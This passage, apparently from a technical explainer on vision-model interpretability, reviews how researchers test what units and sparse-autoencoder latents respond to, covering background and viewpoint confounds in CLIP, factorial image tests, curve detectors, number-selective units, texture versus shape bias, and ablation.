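2. Hide one cluster by blocking attention to its patches in every layer, so that CLIP's summary of the image cannot draw on them.
3. Measure how far the image's similarity to the class name falls.
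4. Repeat for each cluster, and divide each drop by the sum of all the drops to get the cluster's weight.

Suppose the similarity to "duck" is 0.30. It falls to 0.22 without the duck cluster and to 0.28 without the water cluster, and removing any other cluster doesn't change it, so the weights are 0.8 for the duck and 0.2 for the water. The method blocks attention instead of painting over pixels, so it avoids the black boxes and gray fills that can mislead a model.

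To check these maps, the researchers replaced pixels with noise, starting with those the map ranked highest. CLIP's accuracy fell faster than with any other attribution method they compared, so the maps locate regions that matter.

They then sorted CLIP's errors. They used a segmentation program to outline the objects in each picture, and counted an error as background-driven if the map for CLIP's wrong answer overlapped more with the background than with the objects. For the remaining errors, they used GPT-4o to judge whether the wrong class looked similar to the right one, as a cheetah does to a jaguar.

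CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, a difference of 14.5 percentage points. Background-driven errors accounted for only 1.4 points of that difference, rising from 2.0% of the easy photographs to 3.4% of the hard ones. As a share of all errors, they rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.3%. About 60% of CounterAnimal errors were confusions between similar-looking classes.

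These numbers weaken the case that background explains the gap, but they don't establish that viewpoint does. They may also understate the effect of background. The map shows which regions make the picture similar to the wrong class. If CLIP classifies a cheetah in the snow as a snow leopard, the main region would probably be the cat, even if the snow caused the error. Comparing the maps for both classes, or replacing the snow, would test this more directly.

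### COVAR

The same researchers made a dataset called COVAR to vary one property at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put each object on 20 backgrounds, which gave 33,000 pictures. They then made 11 variants of each picture: four smaller sizes, two new viewpoints, a horizontal and a vertical flip, a rotation, a shift and a crop. The dataset has 396,000 images, including the starting pictures.

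A program called Zero123+ produced the new viewpoints from a single picture. For the smaller sizes, an image generator extended the scene outward so the object filled less of the frame.

The table shows results for one version of CLIP, a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B. The paper gives each type of error as a share of all errors, but the table gives it as a share of all pictures, so each row adds up to 100%.

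| | Correct | Background-driven | Similar-looking class | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pictures | 62.2% | 5.9% | 19.6% | 12.3% |
| Vertical flip | 48.3% | 7.9% | 26.0% | 17.9% |
| New viewpoint | 30.3% | 11.9% | 25.1% | 32.7% |
| Smaller size | 32.6% | 20.4% | 21.0% | 26.0% |

A new viewpoint and a smaller size lowered accuracy by about the same amount. The share of errors driven by the background rose only from 15.7% to 17.1% with a new viewpoint, but was 30.2% at smaller sizes. The paper concludes that errors under viewpoint changes reflect a general lack of robustness more than reliance on the background.

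That is fair as a comparison between the two, though a new viewpoint still doubled the number of errors caused by the background. These make up about a fifth of the errors added by a new viewpoint and about half of those added by smaller sizes.

The pattern held across the 18 versions of CLIP and SigLIP in the study. The most accurate version's score fell from 65.2% to 36.7% with new viewpoints and to 39.3% at smaller sizes. Horizontal flips lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points for most versions, which is consistent with photographs showing animals and vehicles facing both ways.

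### How far to trust the COVAR results

An image generator made every viewpoint variant, and it had to invent any side of the object that the original photograph did not show. If it invented that side badly, the classifier would fail for reasons unrelated to viewpoint. The "other errors" column, which covers cases where CLIP focused on an object and named something that doesn't look like the right class, grew by 20 points with a new viewpoint, more than the other two columns together. This is some cause for concern because distorted objects would produce such errors, although a truly unfamiliar view could as well.

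It would help to include a control in which pictures go through the same program but keep their original viewpoint, but COVAR's list of variants does not include one. This control would serve the same purpose as pasting a duck back onto its original pond background.

The method for sorting errors creates a different problem for the size results. With 196 patches and seven clusters, the average cluster has 28 patches. Suppose a small object covers two patches and falls into a cluster of that size. The cluster's intersection over union is 2/28, or 0.07, with the object and 26/196, or 0.13, with the background. The error would count as background-driven even though the cluster contains the whole object. A small object may get its own cluster, which would avoid this problem, but some of the rise from 5.9% to 20.4% could come from the sorting method.

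Shrinking an object also removes detail. A bird 160 pixels wide is only 20 pixels wide when shrunk to an eighth of its width. A model could fail to recognize it because the markings are gone, rather than because the bird is small. Enlarging the shrunken picture to its original size would help distinguish these causes, since it restores the bird's size but not the lost detail.

Backgrounds and viewpoints can also interact. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) replaced the backgrounds of objects in odd poses with plain gray. Most models then did worse, because the scene had helped them make up for objects they could not recognize. The strongest models did better, because the scene had interfered with recognition. A background test that uses only ordinary poses could therefore understate how much a model relies on the scene when the object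 is hard to recognize.

### Viewpoint in DINOv3 and other recent models

Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026), in *PoseBench*, tested whether representations change with pose in an orderly way. They used 125 objects, each rendered in 162 known orientations. For a new picture of an object, they ranked that object's 162 renderings by how well their patch vectors matched the picture's, using only patches on the object. In an orderly representation, the best matches should also be the closest in orientation.

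The difference between two orientations is the angle *d* of the single turn that takes one to the other. For rotation matrices *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, it is

*d* = arccos((tr(*R*ₐᵀ*R*ᵦ) − 1)/2),

and the pose similarity is 1 − *d*/180°. Two views 45 degrees apart have a similarity of 0.75. Many objects look the same from several directions, as a plain bottle does when it turns on its axis, so the researchers use the smallest angle over all equivalent orientations. Without this rule, a model would lose points for failing to tell identical pictures apart.

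The score for a ranking gives the most weight to the top places and reaches 1 when the five best matches are the closest possible. A random ranking would score well above 0, since even a rendering 90 degrees off has a similarity of 0.5. The table shows averages for several families of models, taken from the last layer after smoothing the scores across neighboring poses.

| | New renderings | Real photographs |
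|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.736 |
| DINOv3 | 0.912 | 0.692 |
| CLIP | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| DeiT III | 0.879 | 0.524 |

None of these models was trained on pose labels, yet all of them order renderings well. Photographs are much harder, with 44% of the top five matches more than 90 degrees off before smoothing, compared with 8% for renderings. The photographs also differ from the renderings in lighting and in how much of the object is hidden, so pose alone does not explain the gap.

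Larger models did not reliably score higher. When each model was tested at its best layer, the smallest DINOv3 (21 million parameters) scored 0.777 on photographs and the largest DINOv2 (1.1 billion) scored 0.771, a difference too small to show which is better.

The choice of layer mattered more consistently. On renderings, 22 of the 31 models did best at a layer slightly before the middle of the network, and the last layer was almost never best. On photographs, the best layer was usually later. *Preserve, Then Resolve* (2026) similarly found that layer 19 of a 24-layer DINOv3 was better than the final layer for matching points on an object between two photographs, especially when the viewpoints were far apart.

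A perfectly invariant representation would do badly on PoseBench because it would make all 162 renderings equally similar. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) ran a test on which invariance improves the score. They stored labeled patch vectors from photographs taken at certain angles, then used the nearest stored vectors to label patches in photographs taken at other angles. The score is the intersection over union between the predicted and true regions, averaged over 15 kinds of object and the background.

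| | Stored views at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° | Stored view at 0° only |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.564 | 0.481 |

DINOv3 thus does well on both kinds of test. The two results are compatible because a representation with hundreds of numbers can have some that stay the same as an object turns and others that vary with its angle. However, the second test is easier than it may look, because the stored views include the same individual objects at other angles. A model can therefore match a particular sofa by its fabric without representing sofas as a category.

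Large changes of viewpoint remain difficult for these models. *Preserve, Then Resolve* reports that both DINOv2 and DINOv3 find fewer of the correct matching points as two viewpoints move apart. In *SOCO* (2026), DINOv3 scored 73.9 and DINOv2 scored 68.9 at matching points between distant views, but the two tied at estimating an object's pose. *DINOcular* (2026) reports that training on several views of the same scene helps most when the change of angle is large.

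A change of camera can also affect a representation more than a change in the scene does. *Same Space or Not* (2026) uses sets of four views in which one contradicts the other three, for example because an object has moved. For versions of CLIP and standard vision transformers, picking the view whose representation was least similar to the rest found the contradictory view only 19–22% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

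All of these tests compare whole representations or patch vectors, so they do not show whether a particular unit is invariant. A researcher can easily adapt the instability measure to a single unit by replacing the cosine distance with the absolute difference in the unit's value. Plotting the value against the angle shows whether any change is orderly. For a patch-level unit, tests of size should use the maximum over patches, because the average falls as an object shrinks even if the unit's value on the object stays the same.

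## Testing a feature with controlled images

The tests of background and viewpoint each measured how much one confound matters. A *factorial test* varies the claimed feature and a confound in the same experiment. It uses equal numbers of images for every combination of their values, so the researcher can calculate the effect of the feature and the effect of the confound separately.

### A two-by-two test

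Suppose a unit is labeled "duck" and a researcher suspects that it responds to water. The researcher makes images of ducks on water, ducks without water, water without ducks, and scenes with neither, then averages the unit's activation over each group.

| | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|
| **Duck** | 8.2 | 0.6 |
| **No duck** | 7.9 | 0.4 |

- The effect of water is the average difference between the columns: ((8.2 − 0.6) + (7.9 − 0.4))/2 = 7.55.
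- The effect of a duck is the average difference between the rows: ((8.2 − 7.9) + (0.6 − 0.4))/2 = 0.25.
- The interaction, calculated as before, is (8.2 − 7.9) − (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1.

The unit responds to water, and a duck makes almost no difference in either setting. In the 10,000 photographs from the first section, the unit would average 7.8 on pictures with ducks and 0.4 on the rest, because 95% of the duck pictures show water. In the factorial test, half of the duck images and half of the others show water, so the effect of water cancels out when the researcher compares the rows.

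The duck effect of 0.25 could be due to the choice of images. Suppose there are 25 sets of four images, and the duck effect varies between sets with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 1/√25 = 0.2, so the true effect could easily be zero. With 400 sets, the standard error is 0.05 and the effect is clearly above zero, but it is still a thirtieth of the effect of water. With enough images, almost any property has a statistically significant effect, so the label should depend on how large the effects are.

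Each additional property with two possible values doubles the number of combinations. Testing images with or without ducks, with or without water, from two viewpoints and at two sizes takes 16 groups of images. Researchers can instead choose each property at random for every image, as ObjectNet did with rotation and camera angle, and estimate the effects by regression. In either design, the results cover only the properties that vary. If every duck is a mallard, the test can't distinguish a unit that responds to ducks in general from one that responds only to mallards.

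Sometimes one combination is enough to reject a label. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes units that respond where a finely patterned area meets a smooth one. The units respond to this change even where there is no object boundary, so they are not boundary detectors. The label "object boundary" would still fit many of their top images, because the change often happens at the edge of an object.

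### Four ways to make the images

| Method | What the researcher controls | What the images lose |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes | Every pixel | Almost all resemblance to photographs |
| 3-D renders | Object, pose, camera, lighting and background | Natural materials and clutter, and any object without a 3-D model |
| Edited photographs | One property of a real scene | Natural edges and lighting near the edit |
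| Generated scenes | Whatever a text prompt can describe | Exact control, because the generator chooses everything else |

Drawn shapes suit units in early layers. A program can set the angle of an arc to a fraction of a degree, but drawing a convincing dog face this way would be hard. Renders can show whole objects, though a model may process them differently from photographs, as DINOv3's scores on PoseBench suggest.

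Edited photographs keep most of a real scene, but the edit can leave traces. Generated scenes are the quickest to make in large numbers, but they are also the hardest to control. An image generator prompted for a duck in a parking lot may add a puddle, so someone has to check the results.

If a unit has low values on every image in a test, its label may still be right, because the unit may not respond to drawings or renders. At least one group of test images should therefore produce values close to those of the unit's top photographs. If none does, the test shows only that the unit responds weakly to these images, and the label remains untested.

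### Curve detectors

One of the most thorough tests with drawn shapes is that of Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*. They studied ten neurons in a single layer of InceptionV1, the classifier whose curve units came up earlier, and made four claims about them:

- *Causality*: the neurons respond to curves, rather than to something that accompanies curves.
- *Generality*: they respond to curves of many sizes, whatever the color, brightness or texture.
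- *Purity*: they have no meaningful second function.
- *Family*: each prefers a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

The researchers first studied neuron 3b:379 using photographs. Many of the images that activated it most showed clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. Without seeing the neuron's activations, one researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and images with no curve. Almost all the images with high activations were curves.

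But high activations are very rare, and most images with curves activated the neuron weakly or not at all. The team therefore weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation. The team explained the rest as noise and labeling mistakes, because attribution maps showed faint curves that the labeler had missed. This explanation is plausible but somewhat circular, since it uses the neuron's own inputs to decide whether an image contains a curve.

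Photographs also aren't labeled with a curve's radius or orientation. The researchers therefore wrote a program that draws curves, and recorded each neuron's activation as they varied both properties. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. A bare arc has no numerals or hands, so this result rules out the interpretation that the neurons detect clocks. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and changing the color had little effect.

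The neurons also responded weakly to straight edges, which raised the objection that they might respond to any shape with the right orientation. To test this, the researchers drew angles made of two straight lines. A neuron responded when either line matched its preferred direction, and responded most strongly to the angle that looked most like its preferred curve. They then drew a series of shapes between an angle and an arc, and the neuron's peak response rose as the shapes became rounder. Straight edges thus appear to be weak examples of the same feature rather than a separate one.

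Barely visible changes in a drawn curve could shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations, so a test with only a few drawings could give a misleading result. The ten neurons also did not cover the full range of orientations, though other units that respond to two orientations help fill the gaps. The neurons responded more strongly to curves with short lines sticking out at right angles, and the team could not establish why.

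Choosing the right label still required photographs. A neuron in the next layer seems to detect upward-facing curves when tested on drawn curves, but it also has puzzling responses at two other angles. The photographs that activate it most show the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues conclude that it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

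Purity is the hardest claim to establish, because no set of images can rule out a rare second function. A later paper by the same team, *Curve Circuits* (2021), looked for evidence inside the network instead. It worked out the curve-detecting algorithm from the network's weights and rebuilt it as an artificial network that people can follow.

Understanding the ten neurons took months instead of the expected week. A sparse autoencoder can have thousands of latents, so testing them requires a faster method.

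### Matching latents to attributes

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues used an automated method to find the latents that are associated with a labeled attribute in photographs, and then to test those latents on pairs of images that differ in that attribute.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with between 128 and 4,096 latents were trained on whole-image representations from CLIP and DINOv2, using two datasets. CUB contains photographs of birds with labels for 312 attributes, such as "striped belly", and COCO contains everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object.

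A latent counts as "on" for an image if its value is above zero. The simplest match for an attribute is the latent whose on-and-off pattern has the highest F1 with the labels. This works badly when an SAE has split a feature, as with the separate latents for car, bicycle and cart wheels described earlier. The researchers therefore also build a small group of latents for each attribute:

1. Choose the latent that best fits the images with the attribute. The score used for this step can favor precision over recall, because other latents can cover the images that this one misses.
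2. Set aside the images that the latent covers, and choose the latent that best fits the rest.
3. Count the group as on whenever at least one of its latents is on.
4. Stop when another latent would not improve the group's F1, or when the group has three latents.

If the three kinds of wheel are equally common and each latent is perfectly precise, F1 for "wheel" rises from 0.5 with one latent to 0.8 with two and 1.0 with three.

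A large SAE has more latents to choose from, so some will match an attribute by chance. The researchers correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

A good match between a latent and a label is evidence only that the two are associated. For example, one latent matched to "sports ball" had four tennis scenes as its top images, and one of them had no visible ball, so the latent may respond to tennis in general.

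### The edited pairs and the perturbation score

For the bird dataset, the researchers gave an image generator a photograph to edit and a second photograph showing the new attribute. The generator had to change, for instance, a plain breast to a spotted one while keeping the bird's pose and background. This produced the 2,933 pairs of *synCUB*. For the everyday scenes, the generator removed every instance of one kind of object, producing the 2,534 pairs of *synCOCO*. The researchers did not add objects because the results often looked unrealistic.

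For each pair, they check whether the group of latents matched to an attribute is on (1) or off (0) before and after the edit. The change is

δ = (state after the edit) − (state before the edit),

so it is 1 if the group turns on, −1 if it turns off and 0 if it stays the same. Δ_add is the average change in the groups for the added attributes, and Δ_rem is the average for the removed ones. The *Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score* is

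TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem.

Suppose 100 edits turn a plain belly into a striped one. The "striped" group turns on in 60 pairs and off in 5, so Δ_add is 0.55. The "plain" group turns off in 40 and on in 10, so Δ_rem is −0.30. The score is 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.85. The maximum score is 2 for pairs like these and 1 for synCOCO, where nothing is added.

The score does not measure how strongly a latent is active. If an edit lowers a latent from 9 to 1, the latent is still active, so the change counts as zero. Klotz and colleagues chose this because they regard a latent that encodes different concepts at different strengths as poorly separated.

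### Trained and untrained SAEs

To find out which measures detect learning, the researchers compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. The matching score was clearly lower for both controls, while TAPAScore was nearly zero, since a latent that fits an attribute by chance should not change when someone edits that attribute.

Some common measures did much worse. The monosemanticity score hardly distinguished the three conditions. Another measure, which trains a predictor to relate latents to attributes, failed on the birds but not on the everyday scenes. A third, which checks whether images keep the same neighbors after passing through the SAE, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

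The researchers also found that SAEs that match the labels better do not always respond better to edits. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of birds, the matching score rose until the SAE had 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. With DINOv2, the fall was shallower for groups of latents. On the everyday scenes, TAPAScore also fell at the largest sizes for three of the four SAE types trained on CLIP, although their matching scores held steady or improved.

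This does not show that large SAEs are worse in general. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, did best on the everyday scenes with 2,048 latents. The bird dataset may also be too small for large SAEs, since the reconstruction error of two SAE types rose as they grew, so the result may not apply to an SAE with 24,576 latents trained on far more images. Some of the TopK SAEs' failures may also come from latents competing for a place in the top *K*.

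### Partly random baselines

An untrained SAE is an easy baseline to beat. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used harder ones, in which part of the SAE stays at or near its random starting values while the rest learns:

- *Frozen decoder*: the latents' directions stay random.
- *Frozen encoder*: the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent stay random, though the threshold can change.
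- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The main tests used language models. On automatic interpretability, the baselines scored 0.87 and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72, respectively, for predicting a concept from a single latent, and 0.73 and 0.72 for changing one fact in the model's output while leaving others alone. Because the baselines scored about as well as the trained SAEs, high scores on these tests are weak evidence that an SAE has learned the model's features.

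The closest results come mainly from the soft-frozen version, whose directions are less random than the name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, so it can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a learned feature. Two random directions in a representation of this size typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. In reconstruction, the fully frozen versions explained about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE. They also scored lower on changing facts. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a verdict against SAEs.

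The team also tested SAEs on artificial representations whose features were known. Each representation was 100 numbers, made by adding up about 20 features from a list of 3,200, and each SAE had exactly 3,200 latents. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance. But a TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three types recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Real data should be harder, because the artificial features occurred independently of one another, while real features such as ducks and water tend to appear together.

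A useful next step for vision models would be to compute TAPAScore for these partly frozen SAEs. If they responded to edits as well as fully trained SAEs, the score would have the same weakness as the other scores.

### Generating tests from a hypothesis

Edited pairs test attributes that someone has already labeled. Researchers have also automated proposing what a unit responds to. An early example is MAIA, introduced by Rott Shaham and colleagues in 2024, an agent built on a language model that can look at the images that most activate a unit, generate or edit new ones, and measure the unit's response. It uses each result to decide what to test next.

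Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, applied a simpler version of the idea to neurons in monkeys. They studied 438 neurons in V1, the first stage of the visual cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate one. An animal cannot look at a million pictures, so the team used a *digital twin*, a network trained to predict each neuron's response to any image. The procedure had five steps:

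1. Run 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twin and find the 15 that each neuron responds to most and the 15 it responds to least.
2. Have a language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, write a detailed caption for each photograph.
3. Have it read the captions and describe what excites the neuron and what suppresses it.
4. Turn the description into prompts and generate new images from them.
5. Adjust the position, size and rotation of each new image to get the strongest (or weakest) response from the twin.

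The last step could produce extreme responses on its own, so the researchers also applied it to random photographs. The table shows the share of neurons whose response to the best image fell within the top or bottom 5% of responses to ImageNet photographs.

| | Images from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, top 5% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
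| V1, bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The descriptions of V1 neurons mentioned edges, orientation and fineness of detail, the same properties that decades of earlier experiments had found. The language model had no special instructions about V1, so this agreement is a good check on the method.

The comparison with random photographs shows that the descriptions contain relevant information, but not that they identify the property each neuron responds to. As in CoSy, a description could name an object and pass even though the neuron responds to the object's usual background, because the image generator may add that background. One V4 neuron was described as responding to round, glossy, eye-like shapes with bright highlights. To test whether it responds only when an eye is present, the researchers could generate glossy and dull versions of both eyes and marbles and compare its responses.

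Lad and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the descriptions on the twin, not on the animals. They also note that the captioning model, the image generator and the twin may share biases, because their training images overlap heavily with ImageNet. Researchers studying an artificial network can avoid the first problem by running the new images through the network itself, but shared biases could still be a problem if the network learned from similar photographs.

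### Edits that change too much

A controlled pair is useful only if the edit changes only the intended property. Klotz and colleagues trained a classifier to flag suspicious edits and had people inspect the flagged edits. For synCOCO, people also inspected all 2,504 pairs that the classifier had passed and rejected 36%. Most of the rejected edits had left part of the object behind.

The bird pairs did not get the same complete inspection. The researchers mixed 150 flagged pairs with 150 unflagged ones and judged them without knowing which were flagged. They rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs and 10.7% of the unflagged ones, so about a tenth of the unflagged pairs in the dataset are probably faulty. Some of the remaining flagged pairs may be faulty too, since the original inspection removed only about 8% of the flagged pairs.

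The researchers also measured how often an edit changes the groups of latents for attributes that it should leave alone. On average, 12% of these groups switched on or off in synCOCO and 21% in synCUB. The researchers consider this low enough to trust the main score, but 21% is not negligible. Some of these changes may come from latents that belong to several groups, as a latent for "yellow" could belong to the groups for a yellow head and a yellow throat. Running each photograph through the generator with an instruction to change nothing would show how much of the effect comes from the generator.

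### The dispute over number-selective units

The number of objects in a photograph is difficult to study on its own because it varies with other properties. For example, ten apples usually cover more of a picture than two. Testolin (2024) reports that the number of objects in natural scenes is related to continuous magnitudes in the same way across several datasets.

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, used drawn dots to separate these properties. They trained a network to classify ImageNet photographs, then showed it 336 images containing between 1 and 30 dots or other shapes. The first of three image sets had dots of random size and spacing, the second kept the total area and density constant, and the third used varied shapes spread over a constant overall area. Each set had seven images for each number.

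A unit counted as number-selective if number had a significant effect on its value (*p* < 0.01) and neither the image set nor the interaction between the two did. Of the 37,632 units in the last layer, 3,601 (9.6%) met this criterion. Each responded most strongly to one number and less to numbers further from it, much like number-selective neurons in monkeys.

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test with more images. With 20 images per combination, only about 2% of units passed, and with 80 none did. In an untrained network tested on the original number of images, 12.8% passed. They concluded that units had appeared number-selective because the original test used too few images.

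Seven images per combination were too few, probably because the test could miss small effects of dot size or density. The second half of the rule requires the image set to have no significant effect. With 80 images, even a small effect becomes significant and disqualifies the unit, even if number has a much larger effect. Chance false positives are a less likely explanation, because a threshold of 0.01 should let through about 1% of units, or 376, however many images there are, and the original test found almost ten times as many.

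The fall to zero is therefore good evidence that none of the units is completely invariant to the image set, but it doesn't show that they fail to respond to number. The rule counts a unit as invariant if the image set has no significant effect on it, so it is too lenient with few images and too strict with many. It would be better to set a maximum size for the effect and use enough images to measure it.

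The two sides also disagree about number-selective units in an untrained network. Zhang and Wu regard their presence as absurd. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, also found such units and concluded that number tuning can arise without learning. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* takes a similar view. Finding the units in an untrained network does show that they need not come from learning to recognize objects, but it doesn't settle whether they respond to number or to some other property of the dots.

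More realistic images give stronger evidence on that question. In *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025) trained and tested networks on 3-D renders of everyday objects. With 16,000 test images, 0.39% of units in a network trained to recognize objects counted as number-selective under a similar rule. Only 0.05% did in a network trained to judge number, although that network was much better at the task. The share of selective units therefore seems a poor guide to whether a network represents number. Brandes and colleagues suggest that the information is spread over many units.

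*Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity* (Chapalain, Thirion and Eger, 2024) reports results from realistic generated scenes. Units that had seemed number-selective on dot drawings predicted the number of objects in these scenes no better than chance, and excluding them improved predictions from the rest of the network. So it may be fair to say that such units respond to the number of dots in the drawings, but not to call them number detectors.

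### Texture and shape

Another well-known controlled test, published by Geirhos and colleagues in 2019, used *cue-conflict* images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. One image has the shape of an airplane and the texture of a clock. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tended to name the object that supplied the texture, while people tended to name the one that supplied the shape. Many researchers concluded that these networks are biased toward texture.

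*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identified three problems with the experiment. The "texture" often included color and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it than of the shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

The cue-conflict images show whether a network classifies by shape or texture when the two disagree, but not how well it does when one of them is missing. To measure this, the researchers took 800 ImageNet photographs of 16 kinds of object and weakened one property at a time. They smoothed away fine texture, removed color, or cut the picture into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A 3 × 3 grid disrupts the overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the shapes of parts. Twenty people took the same test,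 with written category names in place of icons.

A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy on images with smoothed texture and 83% with the 3 × 3 grid, but only 28% with the 6 × 6 grid, where people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on the shapes of parts and not on texture.

The 80% and 28% figures are not directly comparable because the changes differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about half the texture, while the 6 × 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. A filter that removed as much texture as the grid removed shape might have lowered accuracy much further.

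The 6 × 6 result is better evidence on its own. Shuffling left the texture almost unchanged, so a network that relied only on texture should have kept most of its accuracy. But shuffling also adds unnatural edges between the squares, which could lower accuracy whether or not the network relies on texture. A ResNet-50 with a more modern training procedure kept 62% of its accuracy on the same images, so the weakness depends on training and does not come from the convolutional design alone.

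Both results could be correct, since a network may follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still recognize most objects when texture is weak. The features a model relies on also depend on its training images. In the same study, models trained on medical images relied most on color, and models trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture than models trained on ordinary photographs did.

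## Checking whether the model relies on the feature

Controlled images can show that a unit responds to water, but not that the model uses the unit to classify a picture as a duck.

### Units that respond but have little influence

In the last layer of a classifier, the score for class *k* is

*s*ₖ = *b*ₖ + Σⱼ *w*ₖⱼ *z*ⱼ,

where *z*ⱼ is the value of unit *j*, *w*ₖⱼ is the weight that connects it to the class, and *b*ₖ is a constant. Suppose a unit has a value of 6 when a picture shows water and 0 otherwise. If its weight for "duck" is 0.01, water adds only 0.06 to the duck score. If its weight is 0.5 for every class, water adds 3 to every score. The classifier's answer and its confidence depend only on the differences between scores, so they stay the same.

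A unit earlier in the network may also have a duplicate. If two water units both have a value of 6 and the next layer uses only their maximum, setting one of them to zero changes nothing.

A unit that responds to water may affect a model's score for "pier" even if it doesn't affect the score for "duck". Some models, such as DINOv2, have no output classes, so a claim about how one of their units is used has to specify the classifier or other system that takes the representation as input.

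### Removing the unit or the property

*Ablation* means setting a unit to zero or to its average value, running the rest of the network, and comparing the output with the original. To ablate an SAE latent, the researcher subtracts the latent's value times its direction from the representation. This leaves the rest of the representation unchanged, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

The choice of replacement value can affect the result. Zero is normal for a latent that is usually off, but if a neuron usually has a value of about 4, later layers may never have received a zero from it in training. The output could then change for that reason alone. The neuron's average, or its value on the other image of a controlled pair, is a safer replacement.

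Ablating a unit shows whether the model's output depends on that unit's value, regardless of what the unit detects. If the output stays the same, another unit may be supplying the same information. Removing the property from the image, for example by replacing water with grass, shows whether the output depends on water at all, but not whether it does so through this unit.

Removing a property from the image and ablating the unit that detects it can give different results. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can use a property to cancel its effect. Suppose a translucent watermark brightens a picture of a dog and raises a dog unit from 5 to 7. A second unit detects the watermark, and the network then subtracts 2. The dog score is 5 with or without the watermark, so removing the watermark from the picture has no effect. With the watermark present,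 ablating the watermark unit raises the score to 7, because the model uses that unit only to keep the watermark from affecting the answer.

A researcher can combine the tests by removing the water from the picture while holding the unit at its original value. If removing the water lowers the duck score from 9 to 5, but only to 8 when the unit is held, about three quarters of the effect passes through the unit. This is better evidence that the model relies on the feature than either test alone, although a high value for the water unit in a picture without water is also an unusual state for the network.

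An attribution map requires neither change, but at best it shows where in the image the evidence is. If the map highlights part of a pond, the model could be responding to the color of the water, its ripples or a reflection.

### Training against selective units

By 2020, ablation studies had given conflicting evidence on whether units that respond mainly to one class help a network. Some found that networks with more of these units generalized no better, or worse, than others. Another study removed many units in succession and found signs that selectivity helps. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, argued that ablation could not settle the question, because other units can duplicate the removed unit and hide its importance, and because removing a unit from a trained network does not show whether the network needed to develop such units during training.

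They changed the training instead. Their selectivity index for a unit is

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average value on its favorite class and μ_rest is its average on the others. A unit that averages 3 on its favorite class and 1 on the rest has an index of 0.5. They added the network's average index to the training objective, with a weight that either discouraged or encouraged selectivity.

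A ResNet-18 trained normally on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity index of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. Discouraging selectivity lowered the index to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. Even at an index of 0.12, accuracy was no worse than with normal training. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, another network lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20.

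A network could satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to combinations of units, so Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective weighted sum of units in each layer. The selectivity of this sum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. In those layers, weighted sums of units could still single out a class even when single units no longer did.

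These results show that a network can work without highly selective units, and sometimes performs better without them, but an ordinary network may still rely on the ones it has. The index also measures selectivity for classes rather than features, so a unit that detects wheels perfectly would get a fairly low score because many classes have wheels.

### Salient ImageNet

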